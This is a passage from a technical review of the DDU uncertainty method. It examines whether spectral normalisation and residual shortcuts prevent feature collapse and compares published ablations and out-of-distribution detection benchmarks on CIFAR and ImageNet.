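The program then compares the estimate with a chosen coefficient. If the estimate is larger, it multiplies W by the coefficient divided by the estimate. With a coefficient of 3, it halves a matrix with norm 6 and leaves a matrix with norm 2 unchanged. DDU runs one round of power iteration per training step, which is usually enough because the weights change little between steps and the program can start from the vector from the previous step. Behrmann and colleagues point out that power iteration underestimates the norm, so the true norm can be slightly above the coefficient.

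The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes setting the coefficient as a trade-off between accuracy and awareness of distance, and the need for careful tuning as a possible obstacle to adoption.

A gradient penalty or a reversible network can also constrain the features. In their 2021 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues found spectral normalisation more stable than a gradient penalty. Reversible networks, which avoid reducing the size of the image, can guarantee the bi-Lipschitz condition, but they use much more memory and can be hard to train.

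### Changes to the ResNet

Mukhoti and colleagues also change two parts of the standard residual network (ResNet) that lose information. Some blocks halve the height and width of the image, so their shortcuts must shrink it too. The standard shortcut does this with a convolution that reads only the top-left pixel of each 2 × 2 patch, so changes to the other three don't affect its output. DDU uses average pooling instead, so all four pixels affect the result. Average pooling still loses some information, because brightening one pixel and darkening another in the same patch by the same amount leaves the average unchanged.

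The other change replaces ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. ReLU turns both −2 and −5 into 0, while leaky ReLU turns them into −0.02 and −0.05, which keeps them distinct but shrinks the difference between them a hundredfold.

### Where the guarantee fails

The derivation requires c to be below 1, but Mukhoti and colleagues used a coefficient of 3 on Dirty-MNIST, their set of clear and artificially ambiguous digits. They chose this value by cross-validation, which compares settings on data held out of training. If g contains two convolutions, each with a norm of up to 3, c can be as large as 9. The factor in the lower bound is then 1 − 9 = −8, and every distance satisfies that bound because distances can't be negative.

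The original SNGP paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), notes that keeping the norm below 1 is sufficient for the bi-Lipschitz condition but not necessary. A network with a larger coefficient may therefore still preserve distances and avoid feature collapse, but the derivation doesn't guarantee this.

Batch normalisation makes the gap larger because it rescales each channel of the network's internal values, which can also stretch distances. In their 2021 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues examined 15 Wide-ResNets trained without spectral normalisation and found batch normalisation layers with Lipschitz constants of up to about 12, with 95% of the channels having constants above 1. DDU applies spectral normalisation only to the convolutions, so even a coefficient of 0.9 wouldn't guarantee that c stays below 1.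 Van Amersfoort and colleagues extended the constraint to batch normalisation, but they too used a coefficient of 3, the lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy.

A more basic problem is that the features have fewer dimensions than the input. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), and a Wide-ResNet-28-10 reduces them to 640 features. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no map to a space with fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz, whatever the coefficient.

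A matrix that turns a picture's 3,072 numbers into 640 features must send at least 2,432 independent directions to zero, so moving the picture along any of them doesn't change its features. A smooth nonlinear network behaves like a matrix over short distances. Someone could therefore take a tiny step in a direction that barely changes the features, find a new such direction, and repeat. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps covers the same distance in pixel space but roughly halves the total change in the features.

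The theorem proves that some pairs of inputs collapse, but not that any such pair consists of a recognisable shoe and a recognisable digit. Most combinations of 3,072 pixel values look like static, and a network could in principle preserve distances among natural photographs while collapsing many of the other inputs.

Mukhoti and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues for the claim that spectral normalisation leads to the bi-Lipschitz condition, but Smith and colleagues prove that the condition cannot hold for the image networks in question. *probly* (2026), which describes a library of uncertainty methods, still makes a weaker version of the claim, calling DDU's feature map "approximately bi-Lipschitz". *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still uses spectrally normalised residual networks to limit feature collapse.

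### Pixel distance and meaning

Even a constraint that preserved distances perfectly would preserve distances between pixel values, which may have little to do with meaning. Suppose a digit contains a vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels long, drawn in white (1) on black (0). Moving the stroke one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, so the new image is √40, or about 6.3, from the original. Closing a three-pixel gap at the top of a 4, which could turn it into a 9, moves the image only √3, or about 1.7. A good classifier has to shrink the distance created by moving the stroke and stretch the one between the 4 and the 9.

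Liu and colleagues address this by stating their theory for a "suitable" distance that reflects meaning. Their example for sentences is similarity in meaning rather than the number of words that differ. But Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that spectral normalisation controls straight-line distance, and that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Loose bounds are therefore partly an advantage. If K_L and K_U were nearly equal, the features would reproduce pixel distances, and the network could hardly learn that a shifted 4 is still a 4.

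### The argument from image frequencies

Smith and colleagues offer a different explanation of why these networks might keep natural images distinct. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, while high frequencies carry fine detail. When the network shrinks an image by keeping only every second pixel, it loses some of the fine detail. An image of alternating black and white columns, for example, becomes indistinguishable from a plain one. Low frequencies survive, so two images that differ in their broad shapes should still differ afterwards.

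The remaining question is whether the layers in between preserve low-frequency differences. Convolutions strengthen or weaken each frequency separately, and batch normalisation rescales each channel as a whole. ReLU units do mix frequencies. Smith and colleagues prove that a ReLU cannot enlarge the low-frequency part of the difference between two images if low frequencies dominate that difference, meaning that no other frequency band of the same width contains more of it. If the convolutions also shrink distances, g shrinks the low-frequency difference by some factor L below 1. By the same reasoning as before, the block preserves at least 1 − L of it. (Their appendix gives the general lower factor for a residual block as 1/(1 + L), which is too high, but this proof uses the correct one.)

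The proof requires low frequencies to dominate the difference at every layer, not just in the original images. Smith and colleagues don't prove that they do, and doubt that anyone could without further assumptions. The proof also requires Lipschitz constants below 1, so it doesn't cover a coefficient of 3.

Tests of the argument used Wide-ResNets trained on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, with coefficients from 0.9 to 9 and without spectral normalisation. Low frequencies dominated 86% of the Fashion-MNIST images, but only 18% to 54% of the internal feature maps checked. The theorem's conclusion held much more often than its assumption. With coefficients below 1, g shrank the low-frequency difference for every pair of images tested on all three datasets.

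On CIFAR-10, this was also true at every higher coefficient and without spectral normalisation. Networks without it did worse on the simpler datasets, passing the test for 86% of Fashion-MNIST pairs in their worst block and 60% of MNIST pairs. The results help explain why residual networks keep photographs apart, but on CIFAR-10 they give no reason to expect spectral normalisation to help. The test compared images within each dataset, whereas feature collapse concerns a familiar image and a novel one. The networks also differed from DDU's, because Smith and colleagues blurred images before shrinking them and moved batch normalisation out of the residual branches.

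Smith and colleagues also searched for collapse by changing a CIFAR-10 photograph in many small random steps, adjusting each step to disturb the features as little as possible. With a spectral normalisation coefficient of 0.9, unrestricted changes of about 4.5 units in pixel space moved the features by 0.89, compared with 0.67 without spectral normalisation. Networks are hard to compare this way because their feature scales differ. Comparisons within one network are fairer, and these went against the theory, which predicts that low-frequency changes should move the features more than high-frequency changes. With a coefficient of 0.9, low-frequency changes moved the features by 0.63 and high-frequency changes by 0.90.

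They attribute this to internal layers where low frequencies did not dominate the difference. When they enforced the condition by filtering out high frequencies after every block, the search no longer found low-frequency changes that left the features nearly unchanged. The filters also greatly reduced the network's accuracy.

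## How much does spectral normalisation improve the density score?

Spectral normalisation doesn't guarantee the bi-Lipschitz condition for the networks that DDU uses, so researchers have to measure its benefit by experiment. In the usual ablation, they train the same network with and without it, fit Gaussians to the features of each version, and compare how well the two density scores separate familiar images from novel ones.

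### The ablation in the DDU paper

Mukhoti and colleagues ran this test on two networks: Wide-ResNet-28-10, which has residual connections (shortcuts), and VGG-16, an older 16-layer network without them. They averaged each result over 25 runs. The table gives the AUROC of the density score in percent.

| Network | Training pictures | Novel pictures | Without normalisation | With normalisation | Change |
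|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.08 | 97.86 | +1.78 |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.94 | 91.34 | +0.40 |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.62 | 91.07 | +0.45 |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 87.54 | 87.53 | −0.01 |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 78.13 | 83.13 | +5.00 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.25 | 89.62 | +0.37 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.55 | 86.37 | −0.18 |
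| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.78 | 86.63 | −0.15 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.65 | 75.99 | +0.34 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 74.32 | 74.06 | −0.26 |

The three gains for Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 are probably real. If the margins that Mukhoti and colleagues print beside their figures are standard errors, as they appear to be, each gain is between five and eight standard errors. Their practical value varies. For house numbers (SVHN), the AUROC without spectral normalisation is 96.08, which means that the score ranks 3.9% of familiar-novel pairs the wrong way round. Spectral normalisation cuts this to 2.1%. For CIFAR-100, it only cuts the share from 9.1% to 8.7%. None of the changes for VGG-16 is distinguishable from zero.

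The softmax entropies of the same networks are a useful control because they don't depend on the Gaussians. For Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation raised the AUROC of softmax entropy by 0.63 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.65 on Tiny ImageNet. Both gains are larger than the density score's, so spectral normalisation may have made these networks slightly better in general without helping the Gaussians in particular. On house numbers, however, the AUROC of softmax entropy fell by 0.39 points while the density score's rose by 1.78.

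The pattern is reversed for networks trained on CIFAR-100. On house numbers, spectral normalisation raised the AUROC of softmax entropy by 8 points and did not change that of the density score. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised the AUROC of softmax entropy by 1 point and that of the density score by 5. The theory of feature collapse does not obviously explain why the density score benefits on house numbers with one training set and on Tiny ImageNet with the other.

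The comparison may also be confounded, because the results without spectral normalisation come from the same networks as the paper's plain softmax baseline. If those were standard Wide-ResNets, they also lacked DDU's average pooling and leaky ReLUs, so the table shows the combined effect of all three changes.

### Do the shortcuts matter more?

Mukhoti and colleagues call the difference between the two Wide-ResNets minimal. They conclude that sensitivity, which they attribute to the shortcuts, matters more than the smoothness that spectral normalisation adds. They base this on the Wide-ResNet's density score, which is 4 to 12 points better than VGG-16's even without spectral normalisation.

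However, the two networks differ in much more than shortcuts. The Wide-ResNet is deeper and more accurate. It classifies 96.0% of CIFAR-10 test pictures and 80.3% of CIFAR-100 test pictures correctly, against 93.6% and 73.5% for VGG-16. When both networks are trained on CIFAR-10 without spectral normalisation, the Wide-ResNet also leads by 5 to 9 points on softmax entropy, compared with 4 to 7 on the density score.

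If missing shortcuts had caused feature collapse in VGG-16, its density score should have worsened more than its softmax entropy. But on CIFAR-10, the density score beat softmax entropy by more in VGG-16 (3.5 to 4.1 points) than in the Wide-ResNet without spectral normalisation (1.6 to 2.2 points). The CIFAR-100 results fit the collapse account somewhat better, since VGG-16's density score was 1 to 2 points worse than its softmax entropy. They are still mixed, because the Wide-ResNet's density score was 10 points better than its softmax entropy on house numbers and 3 points worse on Tiny ImageNet.

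Architecture also matters among networks that have both shortcuts and spectral normalisation. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with the full DDU recipe, its density score had an AUROC of 94.77 on house numbers, about 3 points below the Wide-ResNet's. Similar architectural differences could account for a good part of the gap between the Wide-ResNet and VGG-16.

Several of the paper's other arguments rest on comparisons that change both the architecture and the normalisation. In the main text, a Wide-ResNet with spectral normalisation usually beats an ensemble of Wide-ResNets, while a VGG-16 without it never beats an ensemble of VGG-16s. Mukhoti and colleagues take this as support for the bi-Lipschitz constraint, but the VGG-16 lacks both shortcuts and spectral normalisation, the two components of that constraint. Their Dirty-MNIST test has the same problem, because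 it compares a normalised ResNet-18 with two unnormalised networks that have no shortcuts.

### Repeating the test with different coefficients

In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) repeated the ablation on a smaller residual network, ResNet-18. They trained it on CIFAR-10 without spectral normalisation, with DDU's usual coefficient of 3, and with a looser coefficient of 7. The table gives the AUROC of DDU's density score, averaged over five runs.

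| Novel pictures | None | Coefficient 3 | Coefficient 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.96 | 89.03 | 88.96 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 89.23 | 89.23 | 89.23 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 90.70 | 90.66 | 90.58 |
| Textures | 95.62 | 95.56 | 95.68 |
| SVHN | 93.61 | 94.59 | 94.81 |
| Random noise | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 |

Spectral normalisation improves the density score by about one point on house numbers, which are again the exception. For the other five sources of novel pictures, the largest change is 0.12 points.

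Even the gain on house numbers may be partly due to chance. A looser coefficient should help less, but 7 did slightly better than 3. Steger and colleagues ran the same comparison for SNGP, which uses a Gaussian process as its output layer, and a coefficient of 7 gave almost the same results as no spectral normalisation. This suggests that a limit this loose seldom changes the weights, in which case it can't have caused DDU's gain. Results on house numbers also varied for their five-network ensembles, whose AUROC was 94.06 without spectral normalisation, 95.02 with a coefficient of 3 and 93.98 with a coefficient of 7.

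SNGP was much more sensitive than DDU to the tighter limit. With a coefficient of 3, its AUROC rose by 7 points on house numbers and 4 on Tiny ImageNet, but fell by 2 on textures. Evidence that spectral normalisation helps SNGP therefore does not necessarily apply to DDU, even though the two methods constrain their networks in the same way.

Steger and colleagues conclude that researchers can add uncertainty scores to existing residual networks trained without spectral normalisation. For DDU on CIFAR-10, their results and those of Mukhoti and colleagues support this. Spectral normalisation improves the density score by one or two points when the novel images are house numbers, and by less than half a point for everything else they tried.

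The five-point gain on Tiny ImageNet is harder to judge, because Steger and colleagues did not repeat the ablation on CIFAR-100. They did use the published DDU code to train Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-100 with spectral normalisation. Their density score had an AUROC of only 54.1 on Tiny ImageNet and 70.7 on house numbers, while Mukhoti and colleagues reported 83.1 and 87.5. The networks seem to have been similar, since the AUROC of softmax entropy on Tiny ImageNet was 82.8 in one paper and 82.6 in the other.

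The discrepancy therefore probably arose from how the two groups fitted the Gaussians. On CIFAR-100, the score can depend heavily on the small constant that the program adds to the variances. When two implementations differ by 29 points, it is hard to attribute a 5-point difference to spectral normalisation.

If spectral normalisation improves the density score, the strength of the constraint should also matter. Postels and colleagues examined this for several single-pass methods, including DDU, and report that for some ways of constraining the features, the constraint's strength correlated only weakly with calibration and with how well the method detected novel inputs.

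A weak correlation is some evidence that the constraint doesn't help, but it could also hide a real effect. A moderate limit may work best, because a very loose one changes nothing and a very tight one stops the network from learning. Performance would then first rise and then fall as the limit tightens, and the overall correlation could be close to zero. Postels and colleagues also cite work suggesting that popular approximations to spectral normalisation behave poorly, so the coefficient an engineer sets may not accurately measure the actual constraint.

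### Taking the shortcuts out

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, tested the effect of shortcuts by removing them from a network and leaving the rest unchanged. They compared networks without shortcuts, with shortcuts, and with both shortcuts and spectral normalisation. They used two methods, DUE, which puts a Gaussian process on top of the features, and NatPN, which estimates the density of the features with a normalising flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one. They did not test DDU, but NatPN is the more similar of the two because it also estimates feature density.

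In a toy problem whose two classes differ along only one of two coordinates, a network without shortcuts could discard the other coordinate entirely. Adding shortcuts largely prevented this. Adding spectral normalisation with a loose coefficient to the network with shortcuts changed little. Charpentier and colleagues therefore credit the shortcuts with most of the protection against feature collapse.

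On real images, the full constraint improved detection of novel inputs for easier tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it made no significant difference for CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a collection of microscope images of tissue. The improvements were also inconsistent across sources of novel images.

Charpentier and colleagues also found that the constrained networks did worse on shifted data, meaning familiar classes in an altered form. In one test, they trained networks on greyscale MNIST digits and then showed them coloured digits. Colour doesn't help distinguish a 4 from a 9, so an unconstrained network can ignore it. A network that has to keep its features sensitive to colour may classify a red 4 less accurately.

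This is the drawback that van Amersfoort and colleagues anticipated with their example of the temperature on a distant planet. A more sensitive network is better at detecting that a red 4 is unusual, but it may be worse at classifying it as a 4. Which matters more depends on whether someone is available to check the inputs the system flags.

The same study also tried to prevent collapse by adding a second network to reconstruct the picture from the features. This should have forced the features to retain more information. It helped slightly on MNIST but not on CIFAR-100, and on the toy problem some features still collapsed completely. The reconstructed CIFAR pictures lacked fine detail.

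### Normalisation before shortcuts

Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, added the two components in the opposite order. They started with a small convolutional network without shortcuts, added spectral normalisation, and then added a shortcut. They trained each version ten times on five of the CIFAR-10 classes. The novel images showed either the other five classes or house numbers.

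One of their scores is close to a Gaussian density score, which they did not include. It uses "orthonormal certificates", which are directions in feature space along which the training pictures have features near zero. The score measures how far a new picture's features extend in those directions, much as the Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to departures in directions where the training pictures vary little. Another score was the disagreement among many output layers that share one network. The table gives AUROC in percent.

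| Score | Novel pictures | Plain | With normalisation | With normalisation and shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Other CIFAR-10 classes | 45.6 | 47.3 | 50.5 |
| Certificates | SVHN | 30.5 | 31.5 | 20.2 |
| Disagreement | Other CIFAR-10 classes | 63.7 | 63.8 | 65.9 |
| Disagreement | SVHN | 67.6 | 64.1 | 73.7 |

Spectral normalisation alone made little difference to the certificates and lowered the AUROC of disagreement on house numbers. Adding the shortcut improved disagreement but made the certificates much worse on house numbers. Their AUROC there was 20.2, which means they usually scored a house number as more familiar than a picture from the training classes.

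The shortcut also raised the network's accuracy from 81.1% to 84.0%, so disagreement may have improved because the network was better overall. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, arguing that the quality of the features matters more than how smoothly they change. In a separate experiment, replacing the small network with a more accurate Wide-ResNet, without spectral normalisation, raised the certificates' AUROC on house numbers from 22 to 79.

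Adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on pictures altered to cause mistakes, is another way to impose smoothness, because it makes the network's output change more slowly as the picture changes. For three Wide-ResNets trained this way, the certificates' AUROC on house numbers was between 51 and 62, compared with 84 for a standard Wide-ResNet. This shows that smoother networks can be much worse at detection. But adversarial training also reduced accuracy from 95% to between 87% and 90%, so this experiment can't separate the effect of smoothness from that of feature quality either.

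Their results for the Mahalanobis detector are more directly relevant to DDU. They fitted Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix to the features of a ResNet-18 that had shortcuts but no spectral normalisation. The AUROC averaged 92.0 on digits, house numbers and textures, slightly above the 90.9 they got from the network's top softmax probability. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet it averaged 82.0, below the top probability's 85.9. Gaussians can therefore work without spectral normalisation when the novel pictures are very different from the familiar ones. The experiment did not include a normalised ResNet-18, so we cannot tell whether normalisation would have helped on the more similar pictures.

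### Can pretraining replace the constraint?

Engineers now often start from a network already trained on a large general collection of pictures or text. This pretraining could reduce feature collapse in a different way from spectral normalisation. A network trained on a thousand kinds of object probably already has features that describe shoes, which a network trained only to read digits would not need. Mukhoti and colleagues suggested that training on very large datasets might produce suitable features, but considered it too expensive or inaccessible for most people.

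Steger and colleagues make a related argument about data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of pictures. A network only needs to check for a straight line to tell a 0 from a 1, so it may mistake a 7 for a familiar digit. CutMix, a form of augmentation that combines parts of different pictures, can join the top of a 0 to the bottom of a 1 and produce something like a 7, which pushes the network to learn more detailed features. They offer this as an explanation of why pretrained networks might avoid collapse, but they did not measure it.

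Charpentier and colleagues tested pretraining with NatPN on a ResNet-50, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and no spectral normalisation. Pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, raised the average AUROC of the density-based score from 85.8 to 89.1 and accuracy from 78.5% to 84.2%.

The average conceals large differences:

| Novel pictures | No pretraining | ImageNet pretraining |
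|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 77.9 | 92.0 |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 78.1 | 90.8 |
| CelebA (faces) | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| Camelyon (tissue) | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| SVHN with pixel values multiplied by 255 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The 14-point gain on house numbers is far larger than any gain from spectral normalisation in the DDU ablations, but there is also an 11-point loss on faces. The gain on STL-10 is harder to interpret because its pictures come from ImageNet, so the network had probably seen many like them during pretraining, although not while learning the CIFAR-100 classes. Tiny ImageNet has the same problem, so it is a poor test of novelty for any network pretrained on ImageNet.

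The same study also tested Swin-T, a small image transformer. Its density-based score had an average AUROC of 90.2, about a point higher than the ResNet-50's. But on the house numbers with multiplied pixel values, its AUROC was 93.3, compared with 100 for the convolutional networks. These should be the easiest novel inputs to detect, since their pixel values are far outside the normal range.

These results don't necessarily apply to DDU's Gaussians, because NatPN trains its normalising flow together with the network, so the features can adapt to the density estimate, while DDU fits its Gaussians to features that are already fixed. When Charpentier and colleagues fixed the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and trained only the flow, the average AUROC fell from 63.9 to 53.5, close to chance. The type of flow mattered even more. In another comparison on CIFAR-100, replacing a simple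 flow with a more flexible one raised the average from 51.0 to 72.9.

Fixed features from a pretrained language model gave weak results too. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues applied their certificates to DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, using messages from five online discussion groups as familiar inputs. The novel inputs were messages from five related groups, or messages with their words shuffled. The certificates' AUROC was about 60, while disagreement among output layers reached 88 on the shuffled messages, so the features evidently contained information about novelty that the certificates didn't capture. Fitting a Gaussian to each class might have captured more of it, since the certificates don't use class labels.

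Pretraining is therefore a plausible substitute for spectral normalisation, and for some kinds of novel input it seems to help much more. But its benefits depend on what the pretraining data contained and on how the density is estimated. An engineer who relied on it for DDU would need to test it on the kinds of novel input that matter in the application.

### The missing factorial experiment

Two ingredients, each present or absent, give four possible networks. A factorial experiment would train all four from the same base architecture. Each of the ablations above leaves out at least one:

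| Experiment | Neither | Normalisation only | Shortcuts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues, Wide-ResNet | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mukhoti and colleagues, VGG-16 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Steger and colleagues, ResNet-18 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Charpentier and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gillis, Spadon and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes |

Together, the two experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues cover all four combinations, but they use different architectures. The experiments in the last two rows each test three combinations on a single architecture, but they don't use DDU's density score.

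All four are necessary because the theory predicts that spectral normalisation prevents collapse only in a network with shortcuts. The DDU ablation is roughly consistent with this on CIFAR-10, where spectral normalisation helped the Wide-ResNet but not VGG-16. It would be much stronger evidence if spectral normalisation stopped helping a Wide-ResNet once its shortcuts were removed.

The experiment would have to keep the pooling, the leaky ReLUs and the constant added to the covariance matrices the same in all four networks. It would also need about as many runs as Mukhoti and colleagues used, because most of the effects are under half a point. Repeating it with and without pretraining would show whether spectral normalisation adds anything to features that are already rich.

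## How well does the density score detect novel inputs?

Researchers usually test the density score by showing a trained network pictures from a second dataset. For example, they might train a classifier on CIFAR-10, then score the CIFAR-10 test set and photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The AUROC measures how reliably the house numbers get lower densities than the CIFAR-10 test pictures. Every picture from the second dataset counts as novel, so no one has to judge pictures individually.

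The test is harder the more the second dataset resembles CIFAR-10, and there is no fixed boundary between near and far novelty. House numbers are far novelty because they look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 is near novelty because its pictures have the same size and source as CIFAR-10's, and its classes include wolves and pickup trucks, which resemble CIFAR-10's dogs and trucks.

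### The original CIFAR results

In 2021, Mukhoti and colleagues compared DDU with the main alternatives of the time. The table gives the AUROC in percent for Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated class scores.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 |
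| Energy | 94.56 | 88.89 | 88.11 |
| DUQ | 93.71 | 85.92 | 86.83 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.13 | 89.97 |
| DDU density score | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 |
| Ensemble of five, predictive entropy | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 97.18 | 91.33 | 90.90 |

DDU had the highest AUROC of any single-network method on all three datasets, although it led SNGP by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-100. It was within a point of the better ensemble score on house numbers and CIFAR-100, and slightly above it on Tiny ImageNet.

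DDU's advantage over softmax entropy was much larger for far novelty than for near novelty. With house numbers as the novel inputs, softmax entropy ranked 5.6% of familiar-novel pairs in the wrong order, and DDU's density score reduced that share by about three fifths. With CIFAR-100, the density score reduced it by less than a fifth, from 10.6% to 8.7%.

The results were similar for other residual networks. With a ResNet-50, Mukhoti and colleagues found that DDU and the ensemble's predictive entropy scored within 0.2 points of each other on both house numbers and CIFAR-100.

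The task is harder when the classifier is trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and DUQ's training did not converge. With Tiny ImageNet as the novel data, DDU's density score on a Wide-ResNet had an AUROC of 83.13, compared with 81.53 for softmax entropy, 78.85 for SNGP and 82.95 for the ensemble's predictive entropy. DDU had a clearer lead when the novel data were house numbers. With a ResNet-50, its AUROC was 87.34, compared with 81.32 for softmax entropy and 84.24 for the ensemble's mutual information.

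An ensemble of five Wide-ResNets still classified CIFAR-100 test images more accurately than DDU's single network, at 82.8% versus 81.0%. DDU may therefore detect novel inputs about as well as an ensemble but make more mistakes on familiar ones.

### Why these tests can't show separation from ambiguity

The usual datasets contain few ambiguous pictures, so a high AUROC in these tests shows that a score can detect inputs from a different dataset, but not whether it can separate novel inputs from ambiguous ones.

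Suppose a novelty score correctly ranks every novel picture above every clear familiar one, but wrongly ranks every ambiguous familiar picture above every novel one. Its AUROC then equals the share of familiar pictures that are clear. If 1% of the familiar pictures are ambiguous, the AUROC is a nearly perfect 99, but if half are, it is 50, which is no better than chance.

The ensemble results in the table are consistent with this. If the test penalised confusion between novelty and ambiguity, mutual information should score clearly higher than predictive entropy. It scored 0.8 points higher on Tiny ImageNet, but 0.6 lower on house numbers and 0.8 lower on CIFAR-100.

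Mukhoti and colleagues listed ten papers on uncertainty and novelty detection to show how common this oversight was. Only two of the ten tried mutual information as a detection score, and none tested whether their scores could distinguish ambiguous familiar pictures from novel ones.

### ImageNet-O

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested DDU on networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. Their novel pictures came from ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 photographs of things outside those classes. The ensembles had three members.

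| Score | ResNet-50 | Wide-ResNet-50-2 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 50.65 | 50.44 | 50.51 |
| Energy | 53.88 | 54.92 | 51.15 |
| DDU density score | 59.44 | 63.15 | 51.73 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 51.19 | 51.83 | 51.89 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 55.46 | 57.98 | 56.56 |

DDU did best on both residual networks, while softmax entropy was barely above chance. But this comparison is hard to interpret because of how Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O in 2021. They took pictures from the larger ImageNet collection that belonged to none of the thousand classes, kept those that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to one of those classes, and then chose the clearest by eye.

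A picture therefore got into ImageNet-O partly because a softmax had failed on it. Networks with similar architectures and the same training data tend to make similar mistakes, so softmax entropy was almost bound to do badly. The selection also puts energy and the ensemble scores at a disadvantage, because they are computed from the class scores. The density score uses the features directly, so the selection probably affects it less. ImageNet-O fairly tests whether the density score can detect some of the pictures that a softmax misses, but it can't show which score is better on novel pictures in general.

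Even on this test, DDU's results were weak. With the ResNet-50, it ranked about 41% of familiar-novel pairs in the wrong order. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, also found ImageNet-O difficult, with an AUROC of 54.3 for a plain ResNet-50 and 55.4 for an ensemble of five. That comparison did not include DDU.

### Independent re-runs

The most useful independent check is the November 2026 benchmark in the *probly* library, which tested DDU and more than 20 other methods using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with three runs each.

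For CIFAR-10, the near dataset was CIFAR-100, and the far ones were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near datasets were SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 pictures from classes chosen for being easy to confuse with the familiar ones. NINCO has 5,879 pictures, and its makers checked each one to make sure it contained no object from the thousand familiar classes, as some pictures in earlier test sets did. The far datasets were textures and iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. None of these sets was built from a softmax's confident mistakes, as ImageNet-O was.

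The table gives a selection of the results, as AUROC in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.2 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| DUQ | 85.7 | 90.2 | not reported | not reported |
| SNGP | 84.7 | 88.4 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| DDU | 89.9 | 93.5 | 68.1 | 79.8 |
| Ensemble of ten | 90.1 | 92.8 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Credal wrapper | 91.8 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 82.8 |

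The CIFAR-10 results agree fairly well with the original ones. DDU beat the plain network by more than two points on both near and far novelty and roughly tied with an ensemble of ten networks. It ranked fifth of 27 methods on near novelty and fourth on far novelty. Every method ranked above it used ten trained networks, so DDU was the best single-network method.

On ImageNet, DDU was still slightly better than the plain network on far novelty, where it ranked eighth of 24, but almost ten points worse on near novelty, where it tied for 21st. DDU's advantage over softmax entropy on ImageNet-O therefore doesn't carry over to near-novel images that weren't chosen to fool a softmax.

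An ensemble's ability to detect novelty also depends on how its outputs are scored. The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the ordinary ensemble, but records the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives to each class. Its novelty score is the difference between the largest and smallest entropies possible within those ranges. This change of formula alone raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 1.7 points for near novelty and 2.4 for far novelty. DDU matches an ensemble scored by mutual information, but does not match the same ensemble scored with the credal wrapper.

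### Why the results differ between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

One likely reason is the number of training images per class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000, many more than the 512 features of a ResNet-18. ImageNet has about 1,280, fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. As with CIFAR-100, the density score can then depend heavily on the small constant that the program adds to the variances.

Having few images per class might also explain the low AUROCs that Steger and colleagues got on CIFAR-100, but Mukhoti and colleagues did much better with just as few. No one seems to have tested this explanation directly, for example by varying only the number of images per class.

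Another possible reason is that the ImageNet networks were trained differently. The *probly* developers fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), while Mukhoti and colleagues trained theirs for 90. If spectral normalisation began only during fine-tuning, it had much less time to shape the features.
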